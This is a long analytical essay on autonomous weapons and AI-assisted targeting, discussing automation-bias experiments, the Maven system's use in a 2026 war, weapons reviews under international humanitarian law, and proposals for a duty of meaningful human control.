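Supervision can fail even when supervisors are trained and trying to do their job. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute both accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and was made worse by the army's practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

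Like the ship's gun, the Patriot defends a known area against airborne targets and has its crew close by. However, friendly aircraft were in the same airspace, and the crews depended on the faulty equipment to recognise them. A supervisor whose only information comes from the machine is unlikely to notice when the machine is wrong. Better discipline at the console would have helped only if the crews had also had another source of information, or more time to consult one.

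Earlier, in 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Psychologists call the tendency to reject good automated advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. These disasters can support both the case for having a human check the machine and the case for reducing human error.

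### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. To measure this, Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from pictures whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each round. In most of these ten rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong was random.

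Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. That is plausible, but the experiment mostly measured how often people switched, and switching is the right response to good advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5, so many of them had good reason to take someone else's advice.

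Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. This time they counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets did so 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time, including rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates were about 8% and 18% when the advice was wrong.

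The difference is large and encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had more training in AI and were much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model can't separate the effect of military training from other differences between the groups. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did. Finally, the cadets were students who lost nothing if they made a mistake, so their results are an imperfect guide to how tired officers would perform in a war.

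Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because, for the cadets, it rests on 516 rounds, close to the total number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and kept it. Those cadets agreed with the machine, so there may be much less aversion in the data than the 45% figure suggests.

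*Black Box Warfare* provides better evidence of aversion. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no automation bias. This is the most realistic of the experiments, and it is a reason to be more careful about assuming that soldiers follow a computer's recommendations. However, it compared trust in two sources, so it doesn't rule out that soldiers approve too many bad targets from both.

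Other experiments have had mixed results. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which a robot gave participants random feedback on whether they had identified enemies and civilian allies correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 20%, though they were more reluctant to abandon an identification of a civilian than of an enemy. In an Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. In simple scenes, the labels made no significant difference.

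These results are less contradictory than they look. The Australian participants could see the scene and relied on what they saw. In the robot experiments, people were more likely to defer to the robot when their first answer was wrong, and they also felt less confident in those cases. People seem to rely on a machine most when they cannot judge for themselves. If so, an officer approving a name from a database is in a worse position than a soldier looking at a labelled picture, because the officer may have nothing to check the score against.

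Long experience with a reliable system may worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to distrust it. An officer whose software is right 99 times in 100 has to stay alert through the sound recommendations to catch the bad one. None of these experiments reproduces weeks of that work, so they probably understate the problem for the most reliable systems.

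### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran put this kind of supervision under far more pressure than any laboratory could. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. Maven, an American platform built by Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

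A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent much longer on each one, because many work at once and planners may have studied a fixed target for years before the war. The size of the staff is more revealing. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 an American corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Some of the others presumably did routine work that nobody needs to do by hand, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

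Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar complaint at a Washington hearing in September. These informed opinions would be easier to assess if the Pentagon published how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they refused.

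Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike that hit a school in Minab. The developer knows the technology, but this warning does not establish that software chose the school. Old intelligence or a human mistake could have led to the same result, with or without Maven.

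Evidence on whether such systems reduce civilian harm is also limited. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after that use began. The software may not have caused the increase, since commanders may also have changed where, how often and under what rules they attacked. But the finding counts against any confident claim that AI had already made these strikes safer.

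With AI targeting software, an officer could examine every target, correctly find each strike lawful, and still help cause far more destruction than earlier armies could. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process might produce 100 targets a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, about 180 times as many. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and admits that armies in a bitter urban war might have caused similar destruction without the software.

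### The cost in speed and accuracy

Many soldiers and engineers object that human control makes attacks slower and less accurate. Hepworth and colleagues think the usual idea of control prevents armed forces from gaining the full military advantage of AI. Wood and colleagues, who are more worried about the trend, expect commanders to come to see the human as a bottleneck as combat speeds up. The objection is clearly right about the ship's gun, because the missile would arrive before a sailor could approve each burst.

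How human approval affects accuracy depends on how well the operator checks each target. The munition in the testing example detects 99% of military vehicles and misidentifies 1% of civilian ones as military. Suppose an operator must approve each strike, catches nine in ten mistakes, and wrongly refuses one in five sound targets. The share of civilian vehicles struck falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the share of military vehicles struck falls from 99% to 79%. An operator who approves almost everything and catches only one in ten mistakes reduces the civilian figure only to 9 in 1,000. Requiring approval therefore reduces military effectiveness, and nominal approval adds delay while saving very few civilians.

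The *Vincennes* seems to show that people can also make things worse. But the crew did so by attacking an aircraft that the system, on the account above, had identified as civilian. If a strike needs both a match by the software and a person's consent, the person can prevent mistaken strikes but cannot add any. Refusing can still cost lives when the target is an incoming missile, which is a good reason to treat missile defence differently from an attack on a building. (Whether autonomous weapons might spare civilians by replacing human judgement altogether is a wider question, which belongs to the argument over existing law.)

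Speed also matters much less in some attacks than in others. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a bridge will still be there in an hour, so checking it properly requires little more than staff time. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, believes that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and were surprised when these did not bring victory in the war in Iran. His judgement concerns only one war, but it weakens the assumption that every minute spent on checking is a military loss.

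The best reply to the objection is that people can exercise control by limiting targets, area and time in advance, without approving every shot. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons make the user enter new limits for every mission, while others offer a choice of pre-programmed modes. Entering the limits takes longer, but it doesn't slow the munition in flight, and it forces the user to think about the particular place before the weapon starts, when there is usually still time.

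Limits on area and time work when the user can learn most of what they need to know from the place and the type of target. They suit targets such as missiles over the open sea, or tanks in a valley that the commander has just surveyed. They are of little use for a list of suspected fighters, because they cannot establish whether a particular person belongs to an armed group, which requires somebody to examine the evidence for each name.

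An army could still limit the number of targets in advance. If a proper review takes half an hour and ten qualified officers each work eight hours a day, they can review 160 names a day, and commanders could refuse to strike more than that however many the software produces. Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany suggest permitting strikes assisted by such software only against high-value targets, or presuming such strikes unlawful if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that high-value targets are hard to define, and that a fixed threshold could encourage the defending side to hide its fighters among even more civilians.

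## Whether existing law is enough

Governments and scholars broadly agree that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it already settles how much of an attack a person has to decide.

### The case for relying on reviews

The argument has four steps:

- IHL covers every weapon, including those that nobody had imagined when states wrote the treaties.
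- It already forbids any weapon that nobody could use lawfully.
- Weapons reviews find such weapons before they enter service.
- A new rule is therefore unnecessary.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, defended this position at length in *Out of the Loop*, calling a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". The American law professors Anderson and Waxman reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They wanted every state to apply weapons reviews to autonomous systems, and expected common standards to develop as governments compared their practices.

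In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Sanders and Copeland described reviews as a critical way to stop inherently unlawful systems and restrict others, if states do them properly. But they also complained that few states do reviews and that no standard method exists. These views are compatible with wanting a treaty. Sanders and Copeland returned to the subject with Rain Liivoja in *The utility of weapons reviews* (2022).

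Human Rights Watch (2021) named India, Russia and the United States as the most notable governments that considered existing law sufficient. Turkey took a similar position at the GGE's last session before the 2026 Review Conference. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL".

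Hardly anyone disputes that IHL covers new weapons. It forbids weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but very few weapons fit that description. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The missiles were too inaccurate for anyone to fire them lawfully at a military target in a city, but Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert, so they were not unlawful in themselves. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians at all is lawful in itself if its users intend it only for places without civilians and can keep it there. A weapon with the same defect would be unlawful if its makers designed it for cities. A developer can therefore often pass this test by narrowing the weapon's intended use.

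Few autonomous weapons would fail even a perfect legal review, and many states do no reviews or keep them secret. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves doubt that reviews will impede the development of autonomous weapons as a class, because a review covers the weapon itself and not its use in a particular attack. They would leave proportionality and precautions out of most reviews.

A fairer version of the argument relies on the commander as well as the reviewer. Schmitt and Thurnher regard the order to launch as the decisive moment. The commander has to understand the weapon's physical limits and the values programmed into it, such as the level of expected civilian harm at which it holds fire. The legal test is whether the decision to launch was reasonable, given what the weapon could assess, how accurately, and how quickly the surroundings were changing. The longer it has been since a person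 last set the weapon's parameters, the less reasonable the decision generally becomes.

This is sensible, and it resembles the time limits that supporters of human control want. But it doesn't establish when a launch becomes unlawful, so two reviewers could disagree without either having obviously misread the treaty. Suppose reviewers in two countries have the same test data on the munition from the earlier comparison, which searches for six hours without a radio link. One approves it for thinly populated areas because the commander can study the area before launch. The other refuses because nobody could stop the munition if a convoy of refugees arrived, and can cite the duty to call off an attack that has clearly become unlawful. The first can reply that this duty applies only if somebody learns of the problem, and that nobody can recall an artillery shell either.

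Even a careful weapons review cannot supply a standard that existing law lacks, because a review only applies that law. *Article 36 Reviews and Addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2016 paper by the organisation Article 36, argued that reviewers have "no shared basis" for deciding how much human control is necessary. Each reviewer can choose a standard for one country's forces, but that standard doesn't bind other countries. The organisation also feared that early approvals would become precedents for later ones before states had discussed the wider question.

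Anderson and Waxman would answer that common standards develop through precedents. That could work if governments compared the results of their reviews, which is why Anderson and Waxman urged the United States to resist its "natural impulses toward secrecy." In practice, states have mostly kept the results to themselves, so other governments have few precedents to follow.

### The case for a new rule

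The opposing argument also has four steps:

- Legal judgements about an attack belong to people.
- Enough autonomy takes those judgements away from them.
- Existing law does not establish how much autonomy is enough to do this.
- A new rule must therefore do so.

At a UN meeting in April 2015, the organisation Article 36 argued that IHL is "a human framework, addressed to humans", and that a machine's calculation is not legal judgement. Additional Protocol I supports this by placing the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Schmitt and Thurnher largely agree, and expect people to keep making the law's subjective judgements unless AI changes dramatically. Anderson and Waxman are more open to machines that apply distinction and proportionality better than soldiers do. Even if such machines existed, the law would still bind whoever decided to use them.

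The claim that autonomy takes judgement away from people is more doubtful. It is more accurate to say that autonomy makes human judgement less specific. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people are never really "out of the loop", because somebody always sets the parameters and decides where and when to launch. That would be true even of a weapon launched once and left to fight for a year, but the judgement made at launch would be too general to take account of any particular target's surroundings. Judgement becomes less specific gradually, so it is hard to say when it stops being good enough.

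Existing law gives little help in locating that point, and this is the strongest argument for a new rule. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico made the related observation that existing law does not contain the concept of meaningful human control.

Practice might fill the gap without a treaty by making "human control" a workable standard, as it has done with "feasible" and "excessive". A treaty would probably be quicker if states could agree on it and its terms were specific. If it required only context-appropriate control, the two reviewers could still disagree about the six-hour munition.

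Another argument for a new rule doesn't depend on any gap in IHL. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues for a binding duty of meaningful human control because the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. One strategic worry, taken from the physicist Jürgen Altmann, is that two sides with very fast autonomous weapons would both feel strong pressure to attack quickly. A weapons review would not detect this danger, because each side's weapons could comply fully with the rules on attacks and still make a war between them more likely.

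### How far an "attack" can stretch

The three main rules of IHL apply to each attack, so their effect depends on what counts as a single attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, and sets no maximum size. The organisation Article 36 argues that an attack must be limited in time and space, because otherwise one approval could cover a whole operation.

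Suppose a commander sends 40 munitions to destroy army lorries on the roads of a province. From experience, the commander expects that one munition will hit a lorry beside a crowded bus and kill ten civilians, but cannot tell which one. The same legal wording can lead to different decisions about these weapons, depending on what counts as an attack. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander weighs ten deaths against 40 lorries and might conclude that the harm is not excessive. If each strike is a separate attack, somebody has to judge each one in its own surroundings, and would almost certainly refuse to kill ten civilians for one lorry.

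The Protocol offers some protection against this. It classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if the attacker treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. But this would not cover lorries on country roads. Even in a town, a lawyer could argue that an attacker whose munitions pick out each lorry individually is not treating the lorries as one objective.

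Some states already judge military advantage broadly. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole". This reading is reasonable for an air raid in which some aircraft draw fire while others hit the target. But it could also help a lawyer argue that a day of autonomous strikes across a province was one attack.

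In a 2017 paper, the organisation Article 36 argued that existing law is insufficient because of this problem. It expressly did not rely on predictions about what machines will be unable to do, so better target recognition would not answer its argument. A perfectly accurate munition used to destroy a lorry would still kill the people on the bus beside it. The weakness is that Article 36 predicts how armies will interpret the law without showing that any have interpreted it that way. A treaty could address the risk with a fairly modest rule requiring a new human judgement after a set time, or before a weapon moves to a new area.

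### Whether a new rule would be redundant

If legal judgements already belong to people, a treaty requiring human judgement might only repeat the law. Turkey's statement suggests this, as does Schmitt and Thurnher's view that people will continue to make the subjective decisions. The organisation Article 36 campaigns for such a treaty, but its claim that IHL addresses humans supports the same argument.

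Supporters of a treaty can answer that people may agree on an implied duty and still disagree about what it requires. Human Rights Watch argues that the dispute over whether existing law is adequate is itself a sign of dangerous confusion. As stated, this argument is too broad, because any government could then create a need for new law by objecting to the old one. Disagreements between states on specific legal questions are better evidence. For example, states disagree about whether an autonomous weapon's attack begins at activation or only later. The answer affects how far ahead the commander must assess the surroundings, and a treaty could settle it in one sentence.

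Whether a new rule would be redundant therefore depends on its wording. A duty to exercise appropriate judgement would probably add little to existing law, but a duty to keep a way to recall any weapon that searches for more than an hour would add a good deal, because many lawyers would deny that existing law requires this.

Governments that call a rule redundant also have to explain why they resist it, since repeating existing law should add no new obligations. They may reasonably fear that other states will read more into the text than they agreed to. Turkey's delegate put on record that the GGE's wording should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. That is a fair precaution against a misreading, but it also suggests that Turkey expected the wording to have some effect.

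### Blinding lasers

Supporters of a treaty often cite blinding lasers as a case in which lawyers approved a weapon and states then banned it. This is broadly right, but the details weaken the parallel with autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988) reproduces the opinion in which the US Army's chief lawyer found anti-personnel lasers lawful. To decide whether blinding a soldier with a laser would cause unnecessary suffering, the lawyers compared blindness with other wounds of modern war. They pointed out that shell fragments, mines and bullets also blind people and often kill them. They also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because it would protect a soldier walking ten metres from a tank, while a laser aimed at the tank could lawfully blind soldiers riding on the outside.

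The reasoning is careful, but the comparison makes the test very easy to pass, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers and almost any injury seems mild compared with death. The comparison also gives little weight to what is distinctive about a weapon designed to blind people.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how states came to ban these weapons. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The experts disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding people with lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule. In January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a protocol openly at the final preparatory meeting. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and members of Congress later pressed the Pentagon to support a ban. On 1 September, Defense Secretary William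 Perry prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. States adopted the CCW protocol six weeks later.

Anderson and Waxman instead say that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. If so, the case would show reviews working well. Other evidence suggests otherwise, though they may have meant a decision made after the policy changed. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that American military lawyers had found intentional blinding legal, and that the change came with Perry's policy. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* mentions a 1994 army legal review in connection with a rifle-mounted laser that could burn out retinas from 3,000 feet. A decision to produce that laser was still imminent in May 1995, so the review had evidently not stopped it. The army ended the programme only in October, after Perry had changed the policy.

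The case is therefore good evidence that states can decide to ban a weapon even when competent lawyers find it lawful under a general rule. It also supports the claim that a specific rule can settle a question on which experts disagree. However, the parallel is limited for several reasons.

The 1988 opinion addressed whether anti-personnel lasers in general were lawful, rather than reviewing a particular weapon. It also concerned the suffering of soldiers, whereas most of the legal dispute about autonomous weapons concerns civilians and who decides to strike. Blindness is one easily recognised injury, while autonomy is a feature of many weapons, including some that protect ships' crews from missiles.

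Schmitt and Thurnher add that states gave up very little under the laser ban, because lasers that blind people temporarily can usually serve the same military purpose. A weapon that has to work when the enemy jams its radio link has no such substitute. This is probably the most important difference, since it affects how willing states are to accept a ban.

The drafting history is less encouraging for supporters of a broad rule on human control. The ICRC wanted to ban blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would accept only a ban on particular lasers. The final text closely follows the wording of Perry's policy. States might likewise accept a ban on a well-defined kind of autonomous weapon, such as one that targets people, more readily than a general duty to keep human control.

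The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans one kind of laser and requires armed forces that use other laser systems, such as range-finders, to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently, including training their soldiers. The two-tier proposal for autonomous weapons similarly combines a narrow ban with a duty on users.

The army's lawyers also cited the earlier failures to agree on a ban as evidence that anti-personnel lasers were legal. If the lasers were already illegal, they argued, "no further regulation would be necessary". Campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons carries a similar risk, because if the campaign fails, governments may cite the failure as proof that the weapons are lawful. Supporters can reduce this risk by presenting each proposed rule as a clarification of existing duties where that is plausible, and by openly calling it new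 law where it isn't.

### Human dignity

Some critics think it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill a person, even if the machine never makes a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points, and that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes. Its 2021 paper quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that dignity depends on how a decision is made and who makes it, as well as on the outcome. He argues that whoever decides to kill must recognise the target as a human being, understand what the loss of a life means, and conclude after reflection that the killing is justified.

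Anderson and Waxman call the dignity objection a moral principle that one either accepts or doesn't. They expect attitudes to change as people entrust their lives to driverless cars and surgical robots. The comparison is not very close, because those machines are designed to avoid killing anyone. Their better reply is that automation arrives in small steps, so critics have to explain which step violates dignity. A machine may contribute far more than a person to a lethal decision long before it acts alone.

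Older weapons raise the same difficulty. A gunner who shells a trench from ten kilometres away doesn't recognise the soldiers in it as individuals. If the shelling respects their dignity, it must be because somebody judged that attacking that trench at that time was justified. The commander of an autonomous weapon also makes a judgement, though it may cover a whole district and people who have not yet arrived there. On this view, the dignity objection is strongest against weapons that search a wide area for people to attack, and it has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles.

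Many people also care more about survival than about who decides. A civilian in a besieged town might well prefer an accurate machine to a frightened or vengeful soldier, and it would be odd to tell that civilian that the soldier showed more respect. If the machines turn out to be safer, critics can still hold their objection, but they have to accept that more people may die if it is acted on.

Weapons reviews are poorly suited to settling whether machines should select people as targets, because Article 36 requires no ethical assessment and lawyers dispute whether the Martens clause provides a basis for one. States that think machines should not do this will probably have to adopt a rule against it.

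### Accountability

Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. A court could hardly convict an operator for a machine's unpredictable actions, which resulted from a process the operator could not understand. Victims who sued the programmers or the manufacturer would also face legal obstacles.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that people program and launch every weapon. Anyone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is an operator who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a place where civilians and soldiers mix. Commanders are also responsible if they knew, or should have known, about such conduct and did nothing. But Schmitt and Thurnher reject the idea that designers are guilty of war crimes when others misuse their system, unless they designed it to commit such crimes.

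This is a good answer for deliberate and reckless crimes, but it is less helpful when everybody acted in good faith. Suppose a commander uses a munition within its approved limits, and it destroys an ambulance because of an error that no test had revealed. Probably nobody has committed a crime. The same is true when an ordinary missile's guidance fails, so autonomy doesn't create a wholly new gap. It probably makes the existing one larger, because more of the outcome depends on software that few people understand and that many people helped build.

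States can also be held accountable outside criminal law. Under the Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case requires it. The victims' families could therefore have a claim against the state even if no individual was guilty of a crime. They would still have to show that the state had broken a rule, which is difficult if the attack was an honest accident.

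A duty of human control would help with this difficulty. Suppose the commander had launched the munition without finding out that a hospital stood in the search area. At present, a prosecutor might have to prove that the commander was reckless about civilian deaths. If the commander had a specific duty to understand the area before launch, failing to do so would itself be a violation, and investigators could establish it from the records. The duty would not make anyone answerable for an unforeseeable fault, and it's not clear that any fair rule could.

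### Fewer civilian deaths

The most attractive argument against a ban is that autonomous weapons might save civilians. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller call people who expect this "techno-optimists" and those who think the weapons will never comply with IHL "techno-pessimists". Anderson and Waxman, who are cautious optimists, suggest that better automation could reduce mistakes in identifying targets, improve estimates of civilian harm and let armies use less explosive force. Machines also don't feel fear or a desire for revenge. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, Anderson and Waxman argue that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains".

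Human soldiers make terrible mistakes. Schmitt and Thurnher cite two American F-15 pilots who shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, after flying close enough to look at them, and the crew of the *Vincennes*, who shot down an airliner they believed was descending although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

These cases support giving people better information more strongly than they support removing them from the decision. Much of the benefit that Anderson and Waxman hope for comes from sensors, precise munitions and software that warns of nearby civilians, all of which also work when a person has to approve the strike. They also expect responsible states to give early autonomous weapons simple rules, such as holding fire whenever the weapon detects a person within a set distance of the target. A treaty on human control could allow or even require such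 rules.

Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, for a total of 400. If new weapons halve the deaths per strike but make attacks so easy that the army carries out 3,000 strikes, the total rises to 600. As with AI targeting software, every strike could be lawful. The optimists may still be right about wars in which the number of targets stays the same.

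The claim is therefore a strong objection to banning all autonomous weapons, which the two-tier proposal would not do. It is a weaker objection to a duty of control, because a commander who understands the weapon and where it will be used is likely to make better use of an accurate machine. It is strongest against a permanent ban on targeting people. If machines eventually recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, such a ban could lead to more deaths, and a single state could block its repeal under the CCW's consensus rule.

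Schmitt and Thurnher thought in 2013 that a ban on autonomous weapons was premature, partly because none had gone beyond the design stage. That reason no longer holds. The Lieber Institute notes that UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had attacked convoys with an autonomous drone, the Kargu-2. The organisation Article 36 warned in 2015 that allowing development during a "legal pause" would make a later ban harder, because states often argue that a weapon they already have must be legal if nobody has prohibited it. A late ban is still possible, since states banned cluster munitions in 2008, long after armies had begun using them. Waiting would produce better evidence on whether autonomous weapons spare civilians, but much of that evidence would come from using them in wars.

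## Using weapons reviews to test for human control

In November 2017, the organisation Article 36 observed that the debate had treated weapons reviews and a duty of human control as competing approaches, and proposed combining them. States would agree an international obligation to ensure meaningful human control, and each state's reviewers would check new weapons against it. The obligation would give reviewers a standard they currently lack, which they could also apply to future weapons.

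This was a change of emphasis from April 2016, when the organisation Article 36 urged states to discuss reviews separately from autonomous weapons, partly because it feared that improving reviews would take time and money away from a treaty. In 2017 it still thought that reviews alone would not be enough. It argued that reviewers apply existing law, so without a new obligation there would be no specific basis for requiring them to examine human control.

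That argument is too strong, because a government can tell its own reviewers to examine whatever it likes, as Norway does with ethical concerns. The Netherlands had argued a month earlier that meaningful human control already follows from existing law and practice, which would mean Dutch reviewers should already be checking for it. A better reason for an international obligation is that no government can decide what another country's reviewers examine.

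Sanders and Cavdarski point out in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024) that a state joining a new treaty would need some form of legal review to find out whether the treaty prohibited a particular weapon.

### The questions for reviewers

The organisation Article 36 arranged its questions under its four elements of human control. In shortened form, the main ones are:

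- **Target profile:** Which military objects match it, which other objects or people also match it, and what could make the matching less reliable in some places?
- **Area:** Can the user confine the weapon to a space small enough for a commander to evaluate the strikes it might carry out there?
- **Duration:** Is the search short enough for that evaluation to stay valid, or could circumstances change so that a strike becomes illegal or pointless?
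- **Information:** Will the commander know enough about when and where the weapon might strike to judge the attack before starting it, and what will the weapon report afterwards?
- **Deactivation:** Can the commander switch the weapon off, or change its settings, once it is active?
- **Responsibility:** Do the procedures allow for command responsibility, and who answers for the technical performance of each component?

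Reviewers would weigh the answers together, with no pass mark for any single question. They could still conclude that some technology never allows enough control, whatever procedures accompany it.

To answer these questions, reviewers need to know both how the weapon performed in tests and how the armed forces will organise its use. They also need to review the weapon again when those arrangements change. The organisation Article 36 gives the example of an armed drone that a person controls directly. If the armed forces reconfigured the drone to take its targets from a separate computer, reviewers would have to examine the whole system again, even though the aircraft was the same.

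### The vehicle-hunting munition under both tests

The munition from the earlier examples detects 99% of military vehicles and misidentifies 1% of civilian ones. In this example, it can search for six hours and has no radio link.

In an ordinary review, the lawyers would probably find that no treaty bans the munition and that its warhead causes no unusual injuries. They would likely approve it for the front, where half the vehicles are military and about 1% of its strikes would hit civilian vehicles, and refuse it for the highway, where half of them would hit civilian vehicles.

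Those figures give no reason for a time limit. In a square search area four kilometres on each side, with the same traffic as in the earlier example (20 civilian vehicles at the start and 30 more every hour), the munitions would examine 200 civilian vehicles over six hours and, at the front, 200 military ones. They would hit 198 military vehicles and two civilian ones, so 1% of the vehicles hit would be civilian. That share would be the same in a 20-minute search, in which they would examine 30 of each.

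With the added questions, reviewers would also consider facts that the percentage leaves out. Of the 200 civilian vehicles, 180 arrive after launch, so the commander can have seen at most 20 of them beforehand. The munition sends no information back, and nobody can switch it off. Reviewers would have to look to the target profile, the area and the duration to compensate for these weaknesses in information and deactivation.

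To set limits, the reviewers need to decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither IHL nor the 2017 proposal contains a number, so this example uses a maximum one-in-ten chance of hitting any civilian vehicle in each search. At a misidentification rate of 1%, the munitions can then examine about ten civilian vehicles. The table compares some possible limits, assuming that the army launches enough munitions to hit everything they identify as a target.

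| Target profile | Search area | Duration | Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of at least one mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All military vehicles | 4 km × 4 km | 6 hours | 200 | 87% |
| All military vehicles | 4 km × 4 km | 20 minutes | 30 | 26% |
| All military vehicles | 2 km × 2 km | 6 hours | 95 | 62% |
| All military vehicles | 2 km × 2 km | 20 minutes | 10 | 10% |
| Air-defence launchers only | 4 km × 4 km | 6 hours | 200 | 2% |

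With the broad profile, neither a smaller area nor a shorter search is enough by itself to meet the limit. The narrow profile, which misidentifies 1 civilian vehicle in 10,000, meets it even in the original six-hour search. The reviewers might still refuse to allow six hours without a radio link, because a correctly identified launcher could have moved next to a school by then.

Reviewers could also cap the number of munitions at four, in case the traffic or the error rate is much higher than they assumed.

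If the commander relaunched each time without checking the road again, eighteen searches in a row would cover the same six hours and expose at least as many civilian vehicles as one continuous search of the smaller square. The 20-minute limit protects civilians only because the commander can look at the road before each launch and decide to wait.

Even good limits therefore leave a lot to the commander's judgment on the day. The calculation for the smaller square assumes that five civilian vehicles are there at the start and 15 more enter every hour. On a market day, 60 might enter every hour, so the munitions would examine 25 civilian vehicles in 20 minutes and the chance of a mistaken strike would rise to 22%. To stay within the limit, the commander would have to cut the search to five minutes or postpone it. Reviewers should therefore express the condition as a maximum of ten civilian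 vehicles and explain how to convert that into minutes.

The reviewers could not have known whether the weather would resemble the test conditions, whether buses would be parked beside the tanks, or how much military advantage destroying those tanks would bring that morning, so the commander also has to assess these.

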